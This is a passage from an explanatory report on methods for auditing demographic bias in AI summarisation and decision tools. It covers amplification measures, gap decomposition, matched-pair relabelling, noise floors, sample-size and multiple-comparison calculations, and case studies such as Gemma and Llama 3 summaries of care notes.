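Even a good formula will mislead if the two things it compares are not alike. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts. They asked it for pictures of people in 62 occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared these with training images whose captions named the same occupation. For each occupation they calculated

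$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training images. The average was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

But the training captions often stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones. Images whose captions mention gender are therefore more balanced between men and women than images whose captions don't. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images overall, but 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender, the same share as among the engineers the model generated.

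When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that left gender out, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. Choosing captions worded like the prompts lowered it to 6.76, and doing both lowered it to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68, but this understates the amplification because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions that didn't, the figure was 2.05. So the model probably did amplify the bias in its training data, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

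The same mistake is easy to make with summaries. If staff only use a tool for long and complicated files, and an auditor compares its summaries with all the notes in the archive, any difference between complicated files and ordinary ones will look like an effect of the tool. The auditor has to compare the summaries with exactly the notes that the tool summarised. These audits can rarely use the training data as a baseline anyway, because the companies behind the main commercial models don't publish it.

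### Splitting the gap between groups

Notes about women and men usually differ before any tool processes them. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) found that biases in news articles confounded their analysis of the summaries, so they generated articles with demographic details they controlled. In summaries of these articles, gender had little effect on which content the models selected, but content that the articles didn't support showed signs of bias. An auditor working with real files can't remove the differences in the notes, but can measure them and separate them from the tool's effects.

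Let $s(x)$ be the score of a source text $x$ on some measure, such as whether it describes the person as anxious. Let $m(x,g)$ be the expected score of the tool's output when text $x$ carries the label of group $g$. To estimate it, the auditor averages over several runs. Write $E_1$ for an average over the first group's texts and $E_2$ for an average over the second group's. The gap in the outputs then splits into three parts:

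$$\begin{aligned}
E_1[m(x,1)]-E_2[m(x,2)] ={}& \underbrace{E_1[s(x)]-E_2[s(x)]}_{\text{input gap}}\\
&+\underbrace{\big(E_1[m(x,2)]-E_2[m(x,2)]\big)-\big(E_1[s(x)]-E_2[s(x)]\big)}_{\text{extra gap from content}}\\
&+\underbrace{E_1[m(x,1)-m(x,2)]}_{\text{label effect}}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that 12% of the notes about women and 8% of the notes about men describe the person as anxious. In the summaries, the figures are 15% and 8%. The auditor then changes every "Mrs" to "Mr", along with the pronouns, and generates the summaries again. Now 13% of the summaries of the women's notes describe the person as anxious, and the figure for the men's notes is still 8%.

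The output gap is 7 points, of which 4 are inherited from the notes. With every note labelled as a man's, the gap is 5 points, so the tool adds 1 point because of something in the women's notes other than the label. Perhaps those notes more often say that the person worries about a relative, and the tool shortens this to "anxious". The remaining 2 points, from 13% to 15%, are the label effect. In total, the tool amplifies the gap by 3 points.

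The three parts need different remedies. A better instruction might stop the tool from turning "worries about her sister" into "anxious". Removing titles and pronouns from the note before it is summarized might eliminate the label effect. Neither would change the 4 inherited points, which the people who write the notes would have to address.

Calling those points "inherited" doesn't make them acceptable. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off. Yet at all realistic cut-offs, the share of people it wrongly rated as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups. Likewise, a summariser that exactly copied the slant in clinical notes would show no amplification.

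### The decomposition behind the split

The method comes from demography and economics, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces its history. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa split the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to differences in their makeup, such as age, and a part due to different death rates among people of the same kind. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently did something similar for wages, using regression. Many papers now refer to a Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, although Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca–Blinder method, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical characteristics.

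The decomposition usually has two parts. The "explained" part comes from differences in the groups' characteristics, and the "unexplained" part from differences in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. For a summariser, the characteristics are the content of the notes. The explained part is the input gap plus the extra gap from content, and the unexplained part is the label effect.

An auditor can test for bias more directly than an economist can. Economists can't observe what a woman would have earned as a man, so they have to estimate it from a regression. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the unexplained part of a gap therefore also contains the effects of anything the researchers didn't observe. With a summariser, the auditor can change the label and run the same note again, keeping everything else in the note the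 same, whether or not anyone has thought to measure it.

That holds only if the relabelling is complete. If an auditor changes "Mrs" to "Mr" but leaves in "her late husband", the model can probably still tell that the note is about a woman. The effect of her gender then ends up in the content part of the split, and the label effect looks too small.

### The choice of reference label

The example used men's labels as the reference, but the auditor could equally label every note as a woman's. Anxiety would still appear in 15% of the summaries of the women's notes. Suppose it now appears in 12% of the summaries of the men's notes, up from 8%. With women's labels on both sets, the gap is 3 points, less than the 4 points in the source.

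| Reference label | Inherited | Extra gap from content | Label effect | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Women | 4 | −1 | 4 | 7 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The tool seems to exaggerate the differences in content with one reference and reduce them with the other. Both splits are correct. They differ because a woman's label adds 2 points to the women's notes but 4 points to the men's, perhaps because some of the women's notes already lead the tool to write "anxious" whatever the title. If the label had the same average effect on both sets of notes, the two splits would be identical.

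This also happens with real data. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) examined deaths among men and women in intensive care. In one subset of patients, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 of these points. With men as the reference, they accounted for −0.7, as if the men had arrived in slightly better condition, though this figure was not significantly different from zero. The team repeated the analysis on 139 subsets. With linear regression, at least one part of the split changed sign in 27 of them, but the change was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. With a more complex machine-learning model, there were sign changes in 76 subsets, and these were significant in 19.

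Kitagawa averaged the two references. Quintero and colleagues advise against relying on the average when the signs differ, because it hides the disagreement. In the table above, the average would make it look as if content makes no difference. They recommend reporting both directions, which for a summariser requires only one more set of runs. Each direction is also easy to interpret. The 2 points measure how the women in these files are affected by their own label, and the 4 points measure how the men would be affected if their notes said "Mrs".

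### When content matters more than the label

The clearest evidence that a tool can treat groups differently without reacting much to labels comes from another task, recommending social media posts. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had given their age, gender and other details in a survey. Three language models repeatedly picked 10 posts from sets of 100.

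When the models were given only the text, authors aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points on average. The models strongly favored posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of the posts by this age group and 15% of those by people aged 18 to 24. The team then added follower counts, likes and similar figures, which generally increased the existing imbalances. Also adding each author's age, gender, race and similar details changed little.

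It's less clear which features of the content were responsible. After Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and other features, the typical association between an author's group and the models' choices shrank by about a third, but most of the significant ones remained significant. The models may have responded to unmeasured aspects of style, including ones that reveal who the author is.

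Another method also takes the source text as its baseline but defines bias differently. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, call a summary biased if it contains information about a person's group beyond what is in the source. In symbols, an unbiased summary satisfies

$$X \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid Z$$

which means that once one knows the source text $Z$, the summary $X$ gives no further clue to the group $Y$. Two models failed this test on speeches from the German parliament. Their summaries contained extra information about both the speaker's gender and their parliamentary group. The team suggests that the models may have memorised parliamentary records during training.

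By this definition, the summaries of Mr and Mrs Hughes would not be biased. The note already contains the title, so the summary can't reveal anything more about the person's gender. The test can show that a model is using outside knowledge of a speaker, but it can't replace swapping the labels.

### Whether context strengthens an association

The label effect is an average over notes and may be larger in some contexts than in others. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) tried to separate a model's general associations with a group from those that context strengthens. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote short messages about energy and climate for a given audience, such as young men or older women. The standalone prompts gave only the audience's gender and age, and the position to argue for. The context-rich prompts also gave a region of the United States and a theme, such as patriotism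 or health.

For the standalone messages, Islam compared how often the models used different types of words, using an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}(c)=\frac{(E_m+1)/(T_m-E_m+1)}{(E_f+1)/(T_f-E_f+1)}$$

Here $E_m$ is the number of words of type $c$ in messages for men, and $T_m$ is the number of words of all the types she counted. $E_f$ and $T_f$ are the same for women. The added 1s prevent division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the type was more prominent in messages for men. For words about taking action and being in control, the ratios were 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. Contrary to the stereotype, words about ability were more prominent in GPT-4o's messages for women, with a ratio of 0.33. Each model wrote only eight messages for men and eight for women in this condition, so a few words could have changed any of these figures.

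The context-rich condition had 440 messages from each model. In all three models, messages for men used more certain language, with more words like "will" and fewer like "might". Islam also combined certainty, active verbs and commands into an index of persuasive force. GPT-4o's messages averaged 0.56 on this index for men and 0.33 for women. Llama's gap was smaller, at 0.12 for men and −0.01 for women, and Mistral's was not statistically significant.

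The paper concludes that context substantially amplifies the differences. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Islam measured certainty and persuasive force only in the context-rich messages. She judged the standalone sample too small for those tests, so there is no earlier gap from which to calculate growth. The results are better evidence that the models wrote differently for men and women when they had plenty of context. (The prompts also asked for messages tailored to the audience, whereas nobody asks a summariser to tailor a care record to the patient's gender.)

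The design is still worth borrowing. An auditor could put the same pair of labels on a one-line note and on a full case file, run each version equally often, and score all the summaries the same way. If the label effect were 1 point for the note and 4 points for the case file, that would be evidence that context strengthens the effect.

### Ratios when the input gap is zero

Some auditors express amplification as a ratio, dividing the output gap by the input gap. In the example about anxiety, this gives 7 divided by 4, or 1.75. With matched pairs, the input gap is zero, so the ratio is undefined however large the output gap is. A very small input gap makes the ratio unstable. If the output gap is 2 points, an input gap of 0.1 gives a ratio of 20 and an input gap of 0.2 gives a ratio of 10, though different samples of the same files could easily produce both input gaps.

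Tokas and colleagues argue for a relative measure on the grounds that introducing bias where there was none is worse than adding the same amount where there was already a lot. Theirs, which they designed for classifiers and their training data, stays between −1 and 1:

$$\frac{\Psi^M-\Psi^D}{\Psi^M+\Psi^D}$$

where $\Psi^M$ is the bias in the model's predictions and $\Psi^D$ the bias in the data. A rise from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. Applied to matched pairs, however, this formula would give 1 to every tool with any gap at all, whether it was 2 points or 20. For matched pairs, the plain difference in percentage points is the most useful figure.

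A zero input gap in real files can also be misleading. Tokas and colleagues imagine cooking photographs of equal numbers of women and men, where most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. A model could learn to associate hairnets with women and produce skewed predictions from data that looked balanced. Similarly, notes might describe women and men as anxious equally often but mention the women's worries about their families more often. The tool could then produce a gap that wasn't in the notes, even if "Mrs" had no effect on its output.

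### Why shortening a text makes gaps look larger

Many studies of wording measure how often certain words appear per 1,000 words. This allows for differences in length but creates a problem when the tool shortens the text. Suppose a typical 1,000-word note contains two slanted words if it is about a woman and one if it is about a man. The tool cuts each note to 100 words and keeps all the slanted words. The rate per 1,000 words rises from 2 to 20 for women and from 1 to 10 for men. The gap has grown from 1 to 10 per 1,000, but the ratio between the groups is still 2 to 1, and every slanted word was already in the source.

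The tool treated both groups the same way, so this tenfold growth is not a bias against women. It may still matter, because slanted words make up more of what a busy reader sees, and women's summaries contain more of them. A fairer measure of the tool's own contribution is the share of the source's slanted words that it keeps in the summary, together with the number it adds. In this example, the tool keeps 100% for both groups and adds none. If it kept 100% for women and 50% for men, it would be treating them differently.

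Shortening can have the opposite effect when an auditor counts the share of texts that contain a feature. Suppose each note mentions anxiety at most once, and a tool drops half of these mentions regardless of gender. The 12% and 8% in the source become 6% and 4% in the summaries, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2 while the ratio stays at 1.5. By the three-part split, the extra gap from content would be −2 points, which looks like a correction in women's favour but results only from dropping mentions at the same rate for both groups. An auditor should report each group's figures as well as the gap, so that readers can see whether both have moved together.

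### Scoring tools that react to gender

Auditors often use software to score thousands of texts for tone or sentiment. If this software rates "she is worried" as more negative than "he is worried", it will give different scores to summaries that differ only in their pronouns. The auditor would then attribute the scoring software's bias to the summariser.

Matched pairs make it easy to check the scorer for bias. Before running the summariser, the auditor scores the source notes. Any gap between the scores of the two notes in a pair comes from the scorer. Subtracting this gap from the result for the summaries isn't a reliable correction, because a short summary may have proportionally more names and pronouns than a long note, which may make the scorer react more strongly.

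It is better to remove demographic cues from the summaries before scoring them. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), models summarised texts that were identical except for the person's demographic details. A script then masked the words that revealed those details, so that only the selection and wording of the information could affect the evaluation. A script can miss less obvious cues, such as a mention of the menopause, so it is worth reading a sample of the masked summaries.

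Masking doesn't help if the scoring rule suits one group's way of writing. *Content vs. Form* (2026) divides the gap in writing scores between students from richer and poorer backgrounds into content, style and a third part. The third part is the change in poorer students' scores when their essays are scored by a rule estimated on richer students' writing instead of one estimated on their own group's. The same problem could arise when summaries of applications or comments quote people directly, because a scorer trained on standard written English might rate a quotation in dialect as less clear. An auditor can test for this by having people score a sample without knowing who wrote the source text, then checking whether they disagree with the automated scorer more often for one group than for another.

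## Building matched inputs and measuring random variation

To measure a label effect, an auditor needs matched pairs of notes and enough repeated runs to separate the effect of the identity cue from chance. The auditor picks the source texts and the cue, makes and checks the swap, and decides on the tests before running both versions. A mistake at any step can create a difference between groups or hide one.

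### Real or synthetic source texts

Real notes, like the care records that Rickman used, contain the abbreviations, repetition and buried facts that a tool has to handle in practice. But they also contain proxies, details that still point to the person's sex or race after the swap, and privacy rules may prevent the auditor from sending the notes to an outside company. With synthetic notes, the auditor controls every detail and knows which facts a summary could have left out. However, synthetic notes tend to be tidy, and a tool may treat groups more evenly when the text is easy to summarize.

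Tests of decisions provide some evidence of this. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) used 3,000 invented cases in ten fields and another 300 built from the charges, ages and criminal records of real defendants. Swapping irrelevant details, such as the person's name, changed GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the cases based on real defendants. Those cases all concerned criminal justice, though, so the subject may explain part of the difference. An auditor who can get permission to use real notes could run the test on a large synthetic set and then repeat it on a smaller set of real notes.

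The notes also have to allow more than one reasonable output. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews asked four models to rate the pain of patients in written cases. Their pilot version included the patient's own rating, and two of the models copied it every time, so no bias could have appeared in their answers. Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating before the main test. A care note that ends "needs two visits a day" could hide bias in the same way. Very clear cases can also hide it. On a second set of cases, 9 of 17 model configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one to any other group more often. Some of the notes should therefore leave it unclear which facts matter most.

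### Choosing the identity cue

Titles and pronouns are the obvious cue for sex, because nearly every note contains them. Race is harder to signal. An auditor can state it, as in "a 78-year-old Black woman", which a model will rarely miss. But many real notes don't mention race, and stating it may help a model detect the test and answer more carefully than usual. Names are more natural, but they also suggest age and class, and a model may not associate a name with the race the auditor intended. Dialect is a useful cue in transcripts and quotations, but changing it alters the wording of the source text.

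*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared such cues in 14.8 million requests to three models for advice on health, pay and the law. GPT-5.2 correctly inferred that a user was Black 99% of the time when the request said so, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and 10% of the time from African American English. Which race got the better answers also depended on the cue. A single cue gave the opposite result from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Many of the gaps were tiny, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results for race.

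The model OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. It was probably reacting to the wording rather than to an inference about race. Dialect speakers get different answers in both cases, but the remedies may differ. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) separates the two possibilities by either stating that someone prefers to write in dialect or showing the model a passage in dialect. An auditor could similarly add a line about the patient's dialect to a transcript in standard English, then test a version with the patient's own words in dialect.

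One name per group is too few, whichever names an auditor chooses. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On a scale from 0 to 10, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of patients from the other seven groups an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have concluded that the model rated White men's pain lower than other patients'.

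### Making and checking the swap

Automatically swapping gendered words easily introduces errors. "Her son helps her wash" has to become "His son helps him wash", but a script that always turns "her" into "his" would produce "His son helps his wash", and the bad grammar may then affect the tool's output. If the note mentions Mrs Hughes's husband, the auditor will usually want to give Mr Hughes a wife, since otherwise the two versions would also differ in sexual orientation.

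The auditor should remove notes that the swap makes implausible. A note about a prostate operation rarely makes sense with "Mrs", and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, rejected combinations such as a "child female employee". The auditor should also remove notes where sex justifies a different summary, such as the one with the haemoglobin reading of 125. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, tested AI agents that make a series of clinical decisions about invented patients. They listed in advance which differences between groups a doctor could defend, and ruled out any claim of bias for those differences. After such exclusions, the results apply only to the remaining cases.

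Someone should read a sample of the pairs, even if software has already checked them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reject any pair in which more than the identity had changed or the text no longer made sense. Two experts then examined 10% of the pairs that passed and approved 93.5% of those. A fault in roughly one pair in 15 matters if the auditor is looking for an effect of only a few percentage points.

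Both the notes and the instructions have to match. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a model declined one request, so they sent it again with an explanation that the patients were synthetic. Because only the reference group's requests had this explanation, two results that had looked like bias were unusable.

A useful control is to change something with no demographic meaning, for example "Mr Hughes" to "Mr Hewitt". If that alters the summaries as much as changing "Mr" to "Mrs", the tool is probably sensitive to any change in the text.

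### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much outputs differ when the same input is run again. Suppose an auditor summarises each version of a note five times and measures word overlap, the number of different words that two summaries share divided by the number that appear in either. Two summaries of the same version overlap by 80% on average, while a "Mr" summary and a "Mrs" summary overlap by 77%. The title can account for only three points of the 23% difference between the "Mr" and "Mrs" summaries, because the other 20 occur even when the title stays the same. Without the repeated runs, all 23 would appear to come from the title.

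Those three points could still be chance if the test used few notes. The auditor also can't tell from them what changed, which might be a synonym or the two falls. Titles and pronouns have to be masked before the summaries are compared. If two summaries each contain 45 different words and are identical except for "Mr", "he" and "his", they share 42 words out of 48, so the overlap is 87.5%. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, avoided this problem by asking for neutral pronouns in summaries of résumés. They found that names reduced overlap by 0.4 to 1 point beyond the noise floor for GPT-4o-mini and by 2 to 7 points for three open models.

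The comparison is fair only if both sides have the same amount of randomness. Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices. When Young and Matthews repeated identical requests to Gemma 3 with a new seed, its decision on strong opioids changed 17.9% of the time. When they changed the patient's identity but kept the seed, the decision changed only 5.7% of the time, which would suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent. When they changed both the identity and the seed, the decision changed 19.3% of the time, close to the 17.9% noise floor.

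A noise floor measured on one system is a poor guide to the noise floor on another. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 cases repeatedly on six models and compared pairs of runs. The share of pairs with different yes-or-no decisions ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across models. Within their main model, the share ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. Setting the temperature to 0 removed all variation in three of four models on the team's own computer, but a model reached over the internet still gave different decisions 2.3% of the time. An auditor should use the temperature the tool uses in practice, and mix the two versions in random order in case the vendor updates the model during the test.

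### Why a flip rate can miss a real effect

Audits of decisions often report a flip rate, the share of matched comparisons in which changing the identity cue changes the decision. The same measure works for any yes-or-no feature of a summary, such as whether it mentions falls. But Bellibatlu and colleagues show that it is a poor way to find small effects. For one note, the expected flip rate is

$$d=\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}+\delta^2$$

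where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the noise floors of the two versions, and $\delta$ is the difference between their probabilities of having the feature. Suppose a tool mentions the falls in 60% of its summaries for Mr Hughes and 50% for Mrs Hughes. The noise floors are 48% and 50%, with an average of 49%, and the flip rate is 50%. A difference of 10 points has raised the flip rate by one point. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence that a tool is fair.

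Counting the direction of the flips works better. If 1,000 notes all had those probabilities, and the auditor ran each version once, about 300 pairs would mention the falls only for the man and 200 only for the woman. With no label effect, the two counts would be roughly equal, and a standard test (McNemar's) would easily detect the difference between 300 and 200. Comparing the counts can still miss a tool that omits women's falls in some notes and men's in others, because the two effects cancel out. Finding those notes requires running each one repeatedly.

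### How many notes to test

For each note, the auditor can calculate the share of "Mr" summaries that mention falls minus the share of "Mrs" summaries that do. Young and Matthews give the smallest average difference that a test is likely to detect as

$$D=2.80\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of notes and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $D$. The number of notes needed is therefore $n=(2.80\,s/D)^2$.

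The size of $s$ depends partly on how many times the auditor runs each version. For a yes-or-no feature,

$$s^2=v^2+\frac{f}{r}$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the true effect from note to note, $f$ is the average noise floor and $r$ is the number of runs. Suppose the noise floor is 20%, the true effect varies by 15 points, and the auditor wants to detect an average difference of 5 points:

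| Runs of each version | $s$ | Notes needed | Summaries to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 698 | 1,396 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 196 | 1,960 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 134 | 2,680 |

Summarizing each note more times reduces the number of notes needed but increases the total number of summaries. Preparing and checking a pair usually costs much more than generating a summary, so five runs would be reasonable here. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many notes.

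The auditor can estimate $s$ from a pilot, as long as it includes enough cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated the same noise floor at 13.6% from four cases and 8.7% from sixteen.

Repeating a few notes many times doesn't make up for having too few notes. Young and Matthews had six cases in their first study. Even if all six had shown a difference in the same direction, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) would have been 2/64, or 0.031. That would not be significant after correcting for the seven groups they compared with White men.

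### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a tool with no bias at all has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Different methods of correcting for this can give different answers. Suppose five measures have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30. Without correction, four would count as differences. The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so the threshold is 0.01 and only one passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on until one fails, so two pass. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.

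The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the differences the auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no more than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and accepts that one and all smaller ones. The fourth p-value, 0.035, is below its threshold of 0.04 (0.05 × 4/5), so four pass.

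The result also depends on which tests the auditor groups together. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between White men and other groups, and 25 had p-values below 0.05. None survived correction across the whole study. When they corrected in groups of seven, six survived, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher, or offered the patient an opioid more often, than it did for a White man. An auditor who chose the grouping after seeing the results could report whichever answer they preferred. The plan should therefore name the main measure, the cue and the method of correction before anyone generates a summary. (Young and Matthews did not register a plan in advance, and they call their analyses exploratory.)

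The plan should also state the largest difference that would be acceptable, because a test with too few notes may miss a real difference. To show that a difference is smaller than 5 points, for example, the auditor checks that its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. Young and Matthews used this method to show that every difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point. But in their first study, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often strong opioids were recommended.

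### A large audit of decisions

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used many of these safeguards. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using applications that were identical except for the name. The models rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants.

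The 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each field and format. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal didn't appear. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings averaged a nonsignificant 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half the advantage in the charity study. For hiring, the team could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage.

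To check that their method could find bias, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. A disparity of 0.50 was estimated at 0.48, and one of 0.25 at 0.19. Disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were estimated at 0.08 and 0.03, which the test could not distinguish from zero. An auditor of summaries could similarly delete mentions of falls from 5% of the "Mrs" summaries and check whether the analysis finds the gap.

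When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models always identified the task as a fairness test in a multiple-choice question, and described it as one in their own words 89% of the time. The second figure fell to 2% when Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by also varying the quality of the applications. In the name-only test, the models ranked the four applicants equally every time. They also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

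The order of the applicants mattered about as much as their identity. In the disguised rankings, being listed first helped an applicant by 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic difference was 0.049, but the data were not sufficient to establish which effect was larger. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that their schedule had accidentally given Black applicants weaker applications under one rewording of the instructions, where those applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

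The models in this audit answered only with numbers, so the results can't rule out a label effect in summaries. A summary could leave out a fall or soften "cannot manage stairs", and a model could summarise two applicants differently but still rate both 4. The audit's methods are more applicable to summaries than its results. When given one application at a time, the models never described the request in their own words as a fairness test, so an auditor should send the two versions of a note in separate sessions. If a tool summarises several people's documents in one request, the auditor should also rotate their order.

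### A null result on discharge instructions

Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, tested longer texts by asking four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to write discharge instructions from data on 100 hospital encounters with HIV patients. Each model received every encounter four times, with only the patient's race or ethnicity changed. The team compared the instructions' tone, subjectivity, reading difficulty, most common words and mentions of named things such as people and organisations.

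Of the 28 main tests with published p-values, one had a p-value below 0.05. That test concerned the named things in GPT-4's instructions (p = 0.047), and no two groups differed significantly after correction. If the tests had been independent, chance would have produced at least one such result about three times in four. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these models did not write in a very different style for different groups.

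Hanna and colleagues could have missed smaller differences, because their tests treated the four versions of each encounter as if they came from unrelated patients. Suppose reading scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the difference between two versions for the same patient has a standard deviation of 4. With 100 patients, a comparison that ignores the pairing can detect a difference of about 4.0 points, and one that uses it can detect 1.1. They also ran each request only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between identical requests.

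The measures could have missed large differences in content too. "See the clinic within two weeks" and "see the clinic within two months" have almost the same tone and reading level, but the second could delay a patient's treatment. None of the measures checked whether the instructions included the right medicines, warning signs or follow-up. The input was also a short table with the patient's demographics, main diagnosis and HIV control, so the models had few facts to choose from. A summariser working from a long case file could leave out many more. To detect these omissions, an auditor has to list the facts in the file and check which ones each summary keeps.

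## Comparing the outputs: omission, wording and tone in care-record summaries

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared summaries of real care notes by tone, topic and choice of words, and checked them for invented diagnoses. Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasised men's health problems more than women's, although the notes were identical apart from gender. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure.

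### The notes and the summaries

Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people who received care from a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. He used the "pen portrait", a description of the person's needs that a social worker writes during an assessment. Of these, 2,030 had at least 200 words. He removed near-duplicates and portraits of more than 500 words (his computer ran out of memory processing them). He also removed portraits that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's gender were swapped, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

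Llama 3 first copied out each portrait with the spelling and punctuation corrected, then rewrote the corrected copy with the other gender. Without the first step, only one version in each pair would have had its typing errors fixed, which might have affected the summaries. Rickman rejected any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or words per sentence, not counting gendered words such as "man". This check would not catch a change from "frail" to "weak", but Rickman reports that the health terms he later counted were equally common in both versions. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

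Four models summarised every version: Gemma and Llama 3, both from 2024, and two models from 2019 for comparison, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each ran with maximum lengths of 50, 75, 100, 150 and 300 tokens, and once with no limit. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. (The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, counts 29,616 pairs, but there were 14,808.)

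### Tone

Before using them on the summaries, Rickman tested three programs that rate how positive a sentence is on the notes. He dropped one, based on a model called DistilBERT, because it rated the men's versions 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a difference this small could matter, because one of the gaps he later found in Gemma's summaries was also 0.007. The other two programs, SiEBERT and Regard, showed no significant difference by gender in the notes.

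He then fitted a mixed model, a kind of regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same notes:

$$y_{imgl}=\beta_0+\beta_m+\beta_g+\beta_{mg}+\beta_l+u_{im}+\varepsilon_{imgl}$$

Here $y$ is the tone of the summary that model $m$ wrote of note $i$, with gender $g$ and length limit $l$. The term $u_{im}$ accounts for differences in tone between notes and in how each model handles a given note, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta_g$ is the effect of a male label on the tone of summaries by BART, the reference model, and $\beta_{mg}$ is how much that effect differs for another model. On SiEBERT, a male label lowered BART's score by 0.009 and Gemma's by a further 0.033. Gemma's summaries of men therefore scored 0.042 lower than its summaries of women, meaning about 4 percentage points fewer of their sentences were positive. On Regard, the gap was 0.007 in the same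 direction.

The more positive tone of the women's summaries did not favour them, because a negative sentence such as "He has dementia and cannot wash himself" helps to establish that someone needs care. An auditor who assumed that positive summaries were favourable would have concluded that Gemma was biased against men.

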